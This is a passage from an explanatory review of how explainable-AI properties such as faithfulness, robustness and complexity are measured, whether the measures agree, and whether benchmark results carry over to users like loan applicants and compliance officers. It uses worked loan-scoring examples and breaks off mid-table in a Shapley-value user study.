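# Choosing explanation properties that carry over from benchmarks to real applications

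## What are explanation factors, and when do they transfer?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past data. It takes in a description of a case and returns an output, such as a score or a label. Many models are too large for anyone to understand by reading them. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make their behaviour understandable. It produces explanations, which are information shown to a person about why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general. Researchers usually compare explanations on benchmarks, which are standard datasets and tasks that anyone can reuse. But doctors, loan officers and bank customers do different work under different conditions, so a high benchmark score helps them only if whatever produced the score also matters in their work.

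### One loan model and two people who question it

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes two people who need explanations of a model that a bank uses to score loan applications. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change so that the next application succeeds. A compliance officer has to decide whether the model relied on an attribute the law forbids it to use, such as race or gender.

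A popular form of explanation for both is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. Suppose, to have some figures to work with, that the model starts every applicant at 81 points, adds 2 for each $1,000 of yearly income, takes off 3 for each $1,000 of debt and (illegally) takes off 1 if the applicant is a woman. The bank lends at 110 points. A woman who earns $30,000 and owes $12,000 scores 104, against 130.5 for the average applicant. An attribution can divide up that gap of 26.5 points:

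| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Effect on the score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $30,000 | $40,000 | +2 per $1,000 | −20 |
| Debt | $12,000 | $10,000 | −3 per $1,000 | −6 |
| Sex | woman | half are women | −1 for a woman | −0.5 |

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls an attribution method "complete" if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output over a reference population (the baseline). SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, are complete.

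The attributions measure how the applicant differs from the average applicant, not what she could most easily change. She will probably read the table as advice to earn more, since income has by far the largest number, but she is only 6 points short and can gain them by either paying off $2,000 of debt or earning $3,000 more. If the bank keeps explanations short by printing only the two largest numbers, the applicant loses almost nothing, but the officer no longer sees the one number relevant to the case. Nofshin and colleagues similarly note that the applicant may prefer to see only the main influences, whereas the officer may want every detail, however small, and needs the details to be accurate.

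Explanation factors include explanation properties and task factors. Explanation properties are measurable qualities of an explanation, such as faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model does), complexity (how much information it contains) and robustness (how little it changes when the input changes slightly). Task factors are features of the user's situation, such as time and expertise, that change which explanation is needed.

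Properties are attractive because they might save work. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, compare the loan applicant with a heart patient who asks what to change to lower a future risk. Both need a list without false positives, because acting on a listed feature should change the output, and both probably need a short list. A scientist who studies a model of protein interactions can tolerate false positives, which domain knowledge will weed out, and would rather read a long explanation than miss a discovery. If the patient and the applicant need the same properties, the bank can learn from an experiment with patients, and can discard unsuitable methods by calculation before it pays for a study with people. Subhash and colleagues say this works if one knows which properties a context requires. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for firmer foundations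 in explainability research, treats that knowledge as still largely missing. It argues that researchers should state the properties an explanation needs for a given purpose, and that faithfulness alone does not determine whether an explanation is useful.

### Three levels of evaluation

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations by how far they are from real use.

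Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, or students use a system that gives homework hints and then sit a test. At the bank, compliance staff would work through actual files, and the experimenter would count the breaches they find. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how well people do the task using explanations written by another human. Because these studies are slow and need experts' time, Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow studies in which the experts do only part of the task.

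Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, often so that lay participants can do it. In the crudest design, participants choose the better of two explanations. Forward simulation is more informative. A participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The prediction is compared with the model's output even if that output is wrong, because the test measures how well the participant understands the model. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees the input, output and explanation, and states what change to the input would produce a different, desired output. This is nearly the applicant's question. Nofshin and colleagues use a narrower variant in which the experimenter names the change (say, ten more points of credit score) and the participant judges whether the model's output will fall. The officer's question fits neither kind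 of simulation, so they use a separate task for it, "forbidden features", in which the participant judges whether a given feature influenced the output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula, with no human participants, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. For instance, a researcher might show that a new method produces fewer non-zero attributions than its rivals. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once someone has shown, with human participants, that the formula or the class of models counts as interpretable. They also accept it when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. Researchers have often skipped testing with people. According to a survey that Nofshin and colleagues cite, only about a fifth of the work on automatic scoring of explanations included users.

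Doshi-Velez and Kim left three questions open about how the levels connect:

1. Which formulas are the best stand-ins for which real applications?
2. What must a simplified task preserve if it is to keep the essence of the real one?
3. What matters about an explanation when one looks for a formula to stand in for its quality to people?

Testing directly whether a formula predicts success in an application requires expensive studies with real users. Showing that the formula predicts success on a simplified task, and that success on that task predicts success in the application, is not a reliable substitute. Even if both correlations are 0.6, the correlation between the formula and success in the application can be as low as −0.28.

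Designing the simplified task is also hard. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, observe that a person who decides with a model's help needs to know when the model is likely to be wrong, and that forward simulation does not test whether an explanation conveys this. They suggest building the task around the qualities that matter in the target setting, for example by asking participants which predictions are uncertain, but this requires knowing those qualities in advance.

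### The proposed factors

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to discover the factors by statistically analyzing a large table of how well each method performs on each real task. Filling each cell would require an experiment, so in the meantime they listed the factors they thought the analysis might find.

The first of their task factors is scope. A global explanation describes the model's general patterns, while a local explanation gives the reasons for a single decision. The rejected applicant needs a local explanation. The officer needs a local explanation for a single file and a global one to look for bias in the model.

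The next two factors are the area and severity of incompleteness. On their account, people need explanations because the formal statement of a problem leaves something out. For example, a bank cannot write down everything it means by fair lending, so it cannot instruct a computer to optimise for it. The area is the part that is missing or underspecified, such as the inputs, constraints, costs or the model's internal structure. The severity is how much is missing. With self-driving cars, one person may be merely curious about how the car decides, while another may want to check a fixed list of sensor readings that would send it off the road. Someone who wants assurance of "safe urban driving", without a complete list of what that involves, falls between them in severity.

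The third task factor is time. A nurse at a bedside has moments to absorb an explanation, while an investigator of discrimination may have hours. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that preventing medical errors at the bedside and flagging abusive posts on social media may call for similar explanations, because both involve a quick decision about one case. The last factor is the user's expertise. A clinician who already groups autism and ADHD as developmental conditions can treat them as one item, and experts may accept, or even prefer, a larger and more sophisticated model that confirms facts they know.

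The method factors describe the explanation itself, in terms of its basic units, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call cognitive chunks:

- the form of the units (raw features, derived features such as "neurological disorder", or whole example cases);
- their number;
- their composition, meaning whether rules or hierarchies build larger units out of smaller ones;
- their interactions, for instance whether they combine linearly, or always push the output in one direction;
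- uncertainty and randomness, and how well people understand them.

The form of an explanation and the number of units in it can't be judged separately, because one example case may contain far more information than one feature. Counting units is therefore a poor way to compare an explanation made of cases with one made of features.

Doshi-Velez and Kim present both lists as non-exhaustive hypotheses. They propose testing the factors one at a time in simplified experiments, but their paper reports no such test. The method list omits faithfulness and robustness, which come from a separate line of machine-learning work on scoring explanations automatically. That work supplied formulas for these properties but little evidence that they help anyone. A team that chooses explanations by "established" factors is therefore relying on conjectures about people and on formulas that have rarely been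 tested with users.

### Two strengths of transfer

A property transfers when it picks out the better explanation both on benchmarks and in a new application. "Better" must be defined by an outcome, such as breaches found, successful second applications, or minutes spent, and whether a property transfers can depend on which outcome is chosen. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, a 2025 user study, actionable explanations significantly raised participants' performance, although their advantage over no explanation was not significant in every comparison. Participants' survey ratings did not differ significantly between groups. A property could therefore transfer to performance but not to satisfaction, or the reverse.

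With the outcome fixed, transfer can be weak or strong. Weak transfer means that a change in the property moves the outcome in the same direction in the new application as on the benchmark. For example, if shorter explanations helped benchmark participants, they also help the officers. This only makes sense within a sensible range and with the other properties held roughly constant. Nofshin and colleagues point out that an explanation that assigns zero to every feature is as short as possible but contains nothing, so they made each of their test explanations as faithful as its other required properties allowed. Even weak transfer can fail. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of explanations based on Shapley values (the quantity behind SHAP) in high-stakes settings, found that analysts who saw explanations with fewer features reported lower confidence, although brevity is usually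 assumed to make an explanation easier to grasp.

The strong sense concerns a choice. A team fits a selection rule on benchmark tasks, for example "take the most faithful explanation with at most five features", and applies it to the candidate explanations for the new application. Transfer in the strong sense means that the chosen explanation does nearly as well there as the best candidate would have done. The shortfall is the regret:

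regret = U(best candidate) − U(chosen candidate)

where U is the outcome in the application, counted so that more is better. Suppose officers find 90% of breaches with a faithful explanation, 70% with a short one, 60% with a robust one and 65% when they see the model's prediction alone. A rule that picks the short explanation has a regret of 20 percentage points. A rule that picks the robust one has a regret of 30, and leaves the officers worse off than if the bank had explained nothing.

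Regret can be zero even when no explanation is worth showing. This happens if the officers reach 65% with every candidate, the same as with the prediction alone. So one also needs the incremental utility, which is the improvement an explanation brings beyond the prediction alone. It is 5 points for the short explanation above and zero in this case. The same case shows that low regret does not imply weak transfer, because the property makes no difference there. Weak transfer does not guarantee low regret either. Faithfulness and brevity may both help in the application, as they did on the benchmark, but a rule that learned their relative weight from patient volunteers can still select an explanation with forty numbers for a busy officer.

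### What changes between the benchmark and the application

A property may survive one kind of change and fail under another, so it helps to separate changes of task, user, data and model.

A change of task has the most evidence of affecting which explanations work best. In the experiment by Nofshin and colleagues, 156 participants passed the comprehension checks and then made decisions about the health of imaginary aliens. Faithful explanations gave the best results on the forbidden-features task. Robust explanations did best on counterfactual simulation, though among all participants they clearly beat only the sparse ones, and the full pattern appeared only in the better-performing half. This evidence suggests that a bank that tested explanations on its loan officers' question would choose badly for its applicants. However, the human participants faced a different underlying function in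 each task, so the task alone may not explain the difference in results. Liao and colleagues studied the user's purpose separately from the field of application by asking 35 experts to rate twelve qualities of explanations. The ratings shifted significantly with the purpose but not with the field, which was loans, hiring, investment, diagnosis or criminal reoffending. Completeness (covering everything the model uses) averaged 4.37 out of 5 for auditing a model and 3.11, the lowest of the twelve, for supporting a decision. These are opinions about importance, and with about seven experts per field the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between fields. Still, they suggest that results may transfer more readily from a medical audit to a loan audit than from a loan officer to an auditor at the same bank.

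Users of the same system can need different explanations. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose engineers may want elaborate explanations for safety while its drivers have time only for concise ones. They conclude that the usefulness of explanations to people should be compared only for the same users and tasks. Guessing what other people want is risky, though. Liao and colleagues also surveyed 32 lay users of an imagined investment tool, who rated compactness at 2.98 on average, below the experts' 3.45.

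Changing the data can change an explanation even when the model and the case stay the same. Suppose the bank has a second branch in a poorer town, where the average applicant earns $25,000. The same woman, scored by the same model, would have an income attribution of +10 there instead of −20, because she earns more than the average applicant. The attributions are complete at both branches. But an applicant who has learned to increase whatever has a negative attribution would overlook her income at the second branch, even though raising it would help her just as much as at the first.

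The model matters because it determines whether properties conflict. If a model looks at one feature and ignores the other 99, a single explanation can be the shortest, the most faithful and the most robust at once, so a benchmark built on that model cannot show which property made the explanation useful. For the invented loan model, which is linear, anyone who knows the baseline can recover each feature's effect from its attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this does not hold for richer classes of model, which include ordinary neural networks. For these classes, a user who has only the output of a complete method that also satisfies a second condition, linearity, cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about whether raising a feature raises the output, or whether the feature has any local effect. These questions are close to the applicant's and the officer's. The theorem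 concerns the worst case over a class of models, but Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on eight standard datasets. Once the question is concrete, they recommend querying the model directly many times. The officer could change only the recorded sex on a file and see whether the score changes.

Moving from a typical benchmark to the bank changes all four at once. If an explanation does well with crowd workers and imaginary aliens but fails with compliance staff, a researcher can't tell from the failure alone which change caused it. To find out, the researcher has to vary them separately, for instance by giving the benchmark task to the bank's officers or using the bank's model in the benchmark task.

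## How are explanation properties measured, and do the measures agree?

Testing whether faithfulness carries over from a benchmark to an application at a bank requires a formula for faithfulness. There are dozens, and the same explanation can score high on one and low on another. If the benchmark and the bank use different formulas, faithfulness may seem not to carry over only because the formulas differ.

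### Four families of formulas

Subhash and colleagues collected the formulas for explanation properties in the machine-learning literature and sorted them into four families: faithfulness, robustness (which most papers measure through its opposite, sensitivity), complexity and homogeneity. Below, f(x) is the model's output for a case x, and E(x) is the explanation of that output, a list with one number per feature.

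A common formula for faithfulness treats the numbers in the explanation as slopes and checks them against the model's behaviour near x:

infidelity(x) = average over x′ of [ (x′ − x)·E(x) − (f(x′) − f(x)) ]²

To compute it, one draws many slightly altered cases x′. For each of them, one multiplies every feature's change by its attribution and adds up the products, which gives the change in output that the explanation implies. One then subtracts the change the model actually makes and squares the difference. A perfect explanation scores zero. (The equation printed in the survey has the model's two outputs in the reverse order, which would penalise even a perfect explanation, but the survey's definition in words agrees with the version here.)

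For sensitivity, a standard formula is the largest change in the explanation within a small distance r of the case:

max-sensitivity(x) = maximum of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. A low score means a robust explanation. A single odd point can determine the maximum, so some researchers use the average change instead, which is also easier to estimate by random sampling. Others divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, so a change between two nearly identical applicants scores far worse than an equally large change between two applicants who differ more.

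The simplest measure of complexity is the number of non-zero attributions. Another is entropy, which depends on how evenly the attribution is spread:

complexity(x) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = |Eᵢ| / Σ|Eⱼ|

Entropy is zero if one feature has all the attribution and highest if every feature has an equal share. It can rank explanations differently from a count of non-zero attributions. The explanation (1, 1, 0) has fewer non-zero attributions than (10, 0.1, 0.1) but higher entropy (0.69 against 0.11).

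Homogeneity concerns whether some other property, usually faithfulness, is equally good for different groups of people. One formula is the average gap between groups:

gap = average of |F(g) − F(h)| over all pairs of groups g and h

where F(g) is the average faithfulness of the explanations given to group g. If a bank's explanations reproduce the model's decision for 95% of men and 85% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points.

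The survey has 80 numbered equations. Some are training objectives or ways to compare two heatmaps, so there are fewer than 80 rival definitions, but eight concern only sensitivity to small, general changes in the input. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 400 measures from 362 publications and merges those that work alike into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly measure faithfulness, which the paper calls fidelity, and three more do so in part. Half of all the groups are based on five or fewer publications, and eight on only one.

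An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues has 28 groups of measures and twelve properties. Six of the twelve concern the content of an explanation (such as correctness and continuity), three its presentation (such as compactness) and three its user (such as coherence with what the user already believes). The three reviews overlap in their main categories but not at the edges:

| What is at stake | Subhash and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues |
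|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the model | faithfulness | fidelity | correctness, completeness |
| Stability under small changes | robustness | continuity | continuity |
| Brevity | complexity | parsimony | compactness |
| Equal quality across groups | homogeneity | no category | no category |
| Match with human expectations | rejected | plausibility | coherence |

The last row is a real disagreement about plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues count twelve groups of measures for it. Subhash and colleagues deny that plausibility is a useful property, because a faithful explanation of a bad model should look implausible. They are surely right in the case of the bank's compliance officer, who is looking for a forbidden attribute, because an officer who expects the model to be fair will find an explanation that leaves out the attribute more plausible than one that reveals it.

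### A near-perfect score that hides the protected attribute

Suppose a bank's model is

f = 3a + b + 0.1c

where a is income, b is savings and c is the protected attribute, coded +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The three inputs are independent, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A method returns the explanation (3, 1, 0), which is exactly right about income and savings and gives the protected attribute nothing.

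Predicting the model's output from the explanation gives an error of 0.1c for each applicant, so the mean squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. The output's variance is 3² + 1² + 0.1² = 10.01, so the explanation accounts for 99.9% of it and looks almost perfectly faithful. But the officer needs to know whether c affects the score, and it does. Two applicants who differ only in group receive scores 0.2 apart, which is enough to change the decision for anyone near the cut-off.

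The explanation (2.5, 1, 0.1) understates the effect of income, so its mean squared error is 0.25, which is 25 times that of the other explanation. A team that picks the explanation with the lower error will discard the only one that answers the officer's question. Squared error weights each mistake by how much it moves the output on average, but the officer wants to know whether an influence exists at all.

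Other formulas in the survey by Subhash and colleagues reverse the ranking. One counts the features that the model uses but that have zero attribution, plus those that the model ignores but that have non-zero attribution. The first explanation, (3, 1, 0), has one such error, and the second, (2.5, 1, 0.1), has none. Another formula, from Dai and colleagues' work on fairness, changes only the protected attribute and compares the change in the explanation with the change in the output. If we again use the explanations to predict the score, the first implies no change although the model's output moves by 0.2, while the second implies a change of exactly 0.2.

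The difference between false negatives and false positives explains much of this. An explanation has a false negative if it omits a feature that matters and a false positive if it lists a feature that doesn't. The officer can tolerate a few false positives because a closer look will rule them out. The rejected applicant can't, because she will act on the list. A single "faithfulness" score combines the two kinds of error in proportions that suit neither the officer nor the applicant.

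### Deletion and insertion tests

Many faithfulness measures for feature attributions rely on removing features and watching the output. The deletion test is the best-known example:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Record the model's output for the complete input.
3. Replace the top feature with a neutral baseline value, such as a grey pixel or the average income, and record the output again.
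4. Continue down the ranking until every feature is at its baseline.
5. Plot the output against the share of features removed, and compute the area under the curve.

If the ranking is good, the output drops quickly and the area is small. The insertion test instead starts with every feature at its baseline and restores the features in order of attribution, so the output rises quickly and the area is large if the ranking is good.

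For the model above, take an applicant with a = b = c = 1 and a baseline of zero. The output starts at 4.1, drops to 1.1 when income is removed, to 0.1 when savings are also removed, and to 0 when the protected attribute is removed too. The area under the deletion curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1, is about 1.08. An explanation that wrongly put the protected attribute first, followed by income, would have an area of 2.35. The test therefore detects a bad ranking, but its score depends only on the ranking. The explanations (3, 1, 0), (2.5, 1, 0.1) and the exact (3, 1, 0.1) get the same score because they put the features in the same order. The officer's question depends on whether a value is zero or just small, which the deletion test does not measure.

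A second problem is that the test can create inputs unlike any in the training data. Suppose it resets an applicant's income to the average but leaves her mortgage, tax payments and savings at a surgeon's level. The output may then change because the combination is unusual, not because income mattered to the original decision. The problem is worse with images, because a photograph with a third of its pixels greyed out looks like nothing in the training data. The choice of baseline also matters, because replacing an already grey pixel with grey changes nothing, however important the pixel was.

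Explanation methods that work by altering inputs have the same weakness, and an adversary can exploit it. Subhash and colleagues cite attacks by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, which probe the model with altered copies of a case. The attacks produce explanations with very many false negatives. A bank could use such an attack to hide discrimination from its auditor.

One remedy, called remove-and-retrain, replaces the most important pixels in every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how far its accuracy falls. Greyed-out images are no longer unfamiliar to the new model, because it was trained on them. But it is a different model from the one the bank uses, and Dembinsky and colleagues point out that retraining can change a model in uncontrolled ways. If the bank records income both monthly and yearly, a model retrained without the yearly figure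 will learn to use the monthly one, so the accuracy will hardly fall even if the original model relied entirely on the yearly figure.

Redundant features also cause problems when the model isn't retrained. For example, a model might approve anyone with either a high salary or a guarantor. Suppose an applicant has both, and the explanation lists only her salary. One faithfulness measure, sufficiency, keeps the listed features and resets the rest. The model still approves her, so the explanation gets the best possible score. Another, comprehensiveness, resets the listed features and keeps the rest. The model still approves her because she has a guarantor, so the explanation gets the worst possible score. Both scores are correct, but sufficiency measures whether the salary was enough for the decision, while comprehensiveness measures whether the decision depended on it.

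### Do faithfulness measures rank methods alike?

The same kind of conflict occurs with real models and standard datasets. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, explained it with three methods, and scored the methods with two faithfulness measures. The first, Pixel-Flipping, is a form of deletion test. The second, Faithfulness Correlation, resets groups of features to a baseline and checks whether the groups with more attribution change the output more. The simplest method, which uses the model's gradient as the explanation, ranked first under one measure and last under the other.

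Hedström and colleagues argue that nobody can check directly which measure is right, because the true explanation of the network is unknown. Their tool, MetaQuantus, instead uses two tests to check whether a measure behaves sensibly. The first adds slight noise to the images or the model's weights, too little to change the predicted class. A good measure should then return similar scores and the same ranking of methods. The second adds enough noise to change the predicted class, which should make the scores worse. MetaQuantus averages the results into a number between 0 and 1.

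On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Pixel-Flipping scored 0.698 and Faithfulness Correlation 0.480. None of the experiment's ten measures, which covered five properties, reached the target of 1. That target is harder to reach than it seems because one component of the score is an average of p-values. A measure whose results vary by a little unbiased noise would get only about 0.5 on that component.

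The ranking component is easier to interpret. Under slight noise, Faithfulness Correlation gave the methods the same rank as before in 34% of cases when the noise was in the images and 33% when it was in the model. Ordering three methods at random would give 33%. Pixel-Flipping gave the same rank in 71% and 72% of cases. The three methods may have been nearly tied under Faithfulness Correlation, so that their order mattered little, but a team could not tell this from the ranking alone.

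Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran a much larger comparison called LATEC. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness. They used nine datasets of images, 3D scans and point clouds, with three model architectures for each dataset. The table gives three methods' ranks among the 17 on images, under six of the faithfulness measures (1 is best). LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels. LRP Attention is a version for transformer models. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from altered copies of the input.

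| Faithfulness measure | LRP Attention | LRP | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| Deletion | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Pixel-Flipping | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| ROAD | 1 | 16 | 11 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 16 | 12 | 13 |
| Sufficiency | 17 | 1 | 8 |

A researcher who wanted to promote LRP Attention could report Pixel-Flipping and ROAD (a deletion test designed to be more consistent), and a rival could report Sufficiency. Averaging the ranks hides this disagreement. LRP Attention's average rank over all 11 measures is about 7.5, which suggests a slightly above-average method, but most of the measures put it near the top or near the bottom. A gap of ten places could also reflect only a tiny difference in scores. Klein and colleagues used ranks anyway because the raw scores have no meaning in themselves and are hard to compare.

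They then tested whether the measures agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. For four methods, including the widely used DeepLIFT, the measures did so in only about 27% of cases on images. For three others, including Kernel SHAP, they did so in a large majority of cases. How much the choice of measure matters therefore depends on the method. For Kernel SHAP on images, almost any faithfulness measure would have shown that the method does badly.

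Close agreement between measures doesn't prove that they are good either. The three complexity measures in LATEC rarely disagreed, but Klein and colleagues distrust them. All three rated heatmaps that highlight one compact region as more complex than heatmaps that scatter attribution over isolated pixels, although the compact ones look simpler to a person. This happened because all three formulas ignore how pixels relate to their neighbours. Because of this flaw, a property measured this way on a benchmark could easily fail to help radiologists.

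Studies disagree about how far a ranking depends on the dataset and the model. Klein and colleagues found that rankings mostly carried over between datasets and architectures of the same kind, with exceptions such as LRP, but changed a good deal between images, scans and point clouds. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that, even within images, rankings differed sharply between models, datasets and test procedures, and were stable only across successive snapshots from the training of a single model. In this more varied setting, ROAD did no better than simple alternatives. Because the two studies used different procedures, the conflict is hard to resolve from the papers alone, and a team would be wise to recompute any published ranking on its own model. A 2025 review by Dembinsky and colleagues still listed the question of when measures agree as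 future work.

### Trade-offs, and when they disappear

Even with a perfect measure for each property, the properties can conflict. In the model 3a + b + 0.1c, for example, shorter explanations are less faithful. The best explanation with one feature, (3, 0, 0), accounts for 89.9% of the variance in the output, compared with 99.9% for two features and 100% for three. Subhash and colleagues mention a proposal to judge an explanation method by the whole curve of faithfulness against number of features, instead of a single point on it. Some measures fix a point on the curve in advance. "Effective complexity" is the smallest number of features that keeps the expected error below a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance for squared error is 0.05, the effective complexity here is two, and the protected attribute, c, drops out. Lowering the tolerance to 0.005 keeps the attribute in, so whoever sets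 the tolerance decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the officer sees the violation.

Faithfulness can also conflict with robustness. An explanation that never changes is perfectly robust but useless, and if the model's behaviour changes abruptly from one applicant to the next, a faithful explanation has to change abruptly too. A popular compromise is smoothing, which averages the explanations of many cases close to the one in question, but the evidence on it is mixed. Subhash and colleagues cite a proof that smoothing improves faithfulness under certain assumptions and an experiment in which it reduced faithfulness. In LATEC, a common smoothing technique made the heatmaps more compact but made no substantial difference to faithfulness or robustness. One can also retrain the model to behave more smoothly, but it is then unclear how closely the new model resembles the old one.

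Making explanations homogeneous, meaning equally faithful for all groups, can lower their average faithfulness, according to work by Balagopalan and colleagues that the survey describes. They suggest that it may be better to maximise faithfulness for the group whose explanations are least faithful.

As with a model that uses only one feature, all these conflicts disappear if the model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. The list (3, 1, 0.1) is the whole loan model. As an explanation, it has no error for any group, is the same for every applicant, and is short enough to read. It is robust because the model is linear, and short because the model has few inputs. With a linear model that has 400 inputs, you still have to choose between a complete explanation and a readable one.

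The robustness score also depends on the form of the explanation. If the bank reports each feature's contribution relative to the average applicant, as in the table in the previous section, the contributions differ between applicants even though the model is linear, and the max-sensitivity is no longer zero. Two teams could therefore explain the same model correctly and get different robustness scores.

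### What a measure has to pass before anyone tests its transfer

A measure has to be repeatable. The team should compute it again with new random draws, with a slightly different baseline and on nearly identical cases, and check whether the candidate explanations keep the same ranking. Noise in the measure weakens the observed correlation between a score and an outcome, which is roughly the true correlation times the square root of the measure's reliability, where reliability is the correlation between two repeated measurements. If reliability is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 with the officers' success rate will show up as about 0.42, and a small study may miss it. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that faithfulness doesn't transfer, when the problem is the formula used to measure it.

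Repeatability isn't enough, since a measure that gives every explanation the same score is perfectly repeatable. In the ImageNet experiment by Hedström and colleagues, the entropy measure of complexity kept the methods in exactly the same order under slight noise. But after the heavy noise its scores got worse in only 23% of comparisons when the noise was in the images and 12% when it was in the model. (For complexity this test is a little unfair, as nothing requires a broken model to have longer explanations.)

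A measure must also respond to differences in quality that the team knows to be real. Testing this requires a model whose workings are known. For *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023), researchers built an artificial classifier and derived the correct explanations from its construction. They scored false positives and false negatives separately, for both pixels that raise the output and pixels that lower it. Two common methods did well on pixels that raise the output, but many of the pixels they flagged as lowering it were wrong, which a single overall score could have hidden.

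Explanations written by human annotators are a poor substitute for a model with known workings. They show how a person would justify the answer, but the model may have reached it in another way. Yet of the 41 groups of measures in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, the one that compares explanations with a reference answer, often written by people, has the most publications. It has 119, while checks against a model with known workings have 12.

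The known difference should be one that matters in the application. For the officer, the team could build a test model in which a forbidden attribute has a small effect, then compare the explanations (3, 1, 0.1) and (3, 1, 0). The deletion test fails because it gives both the same score. Mean squared error changes by only 0.01, which would probably be lost in the noise of a real evaluation. The count of wrongly omitted features rises from zero to one, so it's the only one of the three measures worth using in a study with compliance staff.

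Finally, the team should compare the measure with others of the same name. Some disagreements come from the settings, such as the baseline or the number of features removed at a time, and may shrink once the settings match. This is a good reason to publish the settings with the score. Other disagreements will remain, like the one between sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the applicant with a guarantor. In that case the shared name is misleading, and the team should treat the measures as separate properties and test whether each one transfers, because explanations with few false negatives may well help officers at every bank while a low mean squared error helps them at none.

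## Do property scores predict whether explanations help professionals?

A measure can pass all these checks and still favour explanations that help nobody. The direct test is to score several explanations, have people make decisions with each, and compare the scores with the results. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* came close to this with eight versions of one popular method. It concluded that the usual scores are "decoupled" from both how clear people find the explanations and how well they decide, but the experiment supports only part of that conclusion.

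### Shapley values and missing features

All eight explanations in the audit are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In explainable AI, the features are the team and the model's output is what they have won. To find a feature's share, one reveals the features of a case one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the expected output at the moment that feature appears:

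φᵢ = Σ w(S) · [v(S with i) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the output expected when only the features in S are known. The weight w(S) is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate v(S). The model needs three inputs, so if we know only the applicant's income, we have to substitute values for debt and sex. The rejected applicant earns $30,000, and the model gives 2 points per $1,000. If we substitute average values for missing features, her income gets −20, as before. If we substitute zeros, it gets +60. If we take the substitutes only from applicants the model approved, who earn $50,000 on average, it gets −40.

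The stand-ins can also depend on the features already revealed. Suppose a simpler model uses only income, at 2 points per $1,000, but anyone with the bank's data could work out an applicant's income from her rent. An applicant who earns $10,000 more than average scores 20 points above average. If her missing income comes from a random applicant, revealing her rent changes nothing, and income gets all 20 points. If it comes from applicants who pay the same rent, revealing her rent first raises the expected score by 20, and revealing her income afterwards adds nothing. Revealing income first gives it all 20 points, so averaging the two orders gives 10 points to income and 10 to rent, although the model never uses rent. If rent were a protected attribute, a compliance officer would see 10 points credited to it.

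More careful computation doesn't prevent such results. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) cites classifiers for which exact SHAP scores rank a feature with no influence on the prediction above the most influential one.

### Eight versions and 3,735 reviews

The audit used five datasets: health risks in pregnancy, German consumer credit, personal income, home-equity credit and card payments from a real fraud-detection system. The researchers trained two models on each, a logistic regression and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Computing exact Shapley values for a payment with 54 features would require evaluating about 18 quadrillion sets of features, so they trained neural networks to approximate each version. They used the same kind of network throughout so that differences between versions would come from the stand-ins and not from the software.

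Participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, short written reasons, and the case data. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. Some reviews had no explanation, for comparison. The researchers assigned the versions at random and did not tell participants which one they were seeing.

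Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. About half of all participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as high, and on every dataset, most of those who answered had no knowledge of the subject. The professionals typically decided about 12% faster than the others but no more accurately. The paper does not report whether the eight versions affected them differently.

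The table shows two of the property scores and the three main human outcomes. The sparsity rank is an average over datasets and models, and a lower rank means the explanation concentrates on fewer features.

| Version | What stands in for missing features | Sparsity rank | Insertion score | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | zeros | 3.97 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
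| Mean baseline | average values | 4.39 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | any values in a set range | 5.25 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
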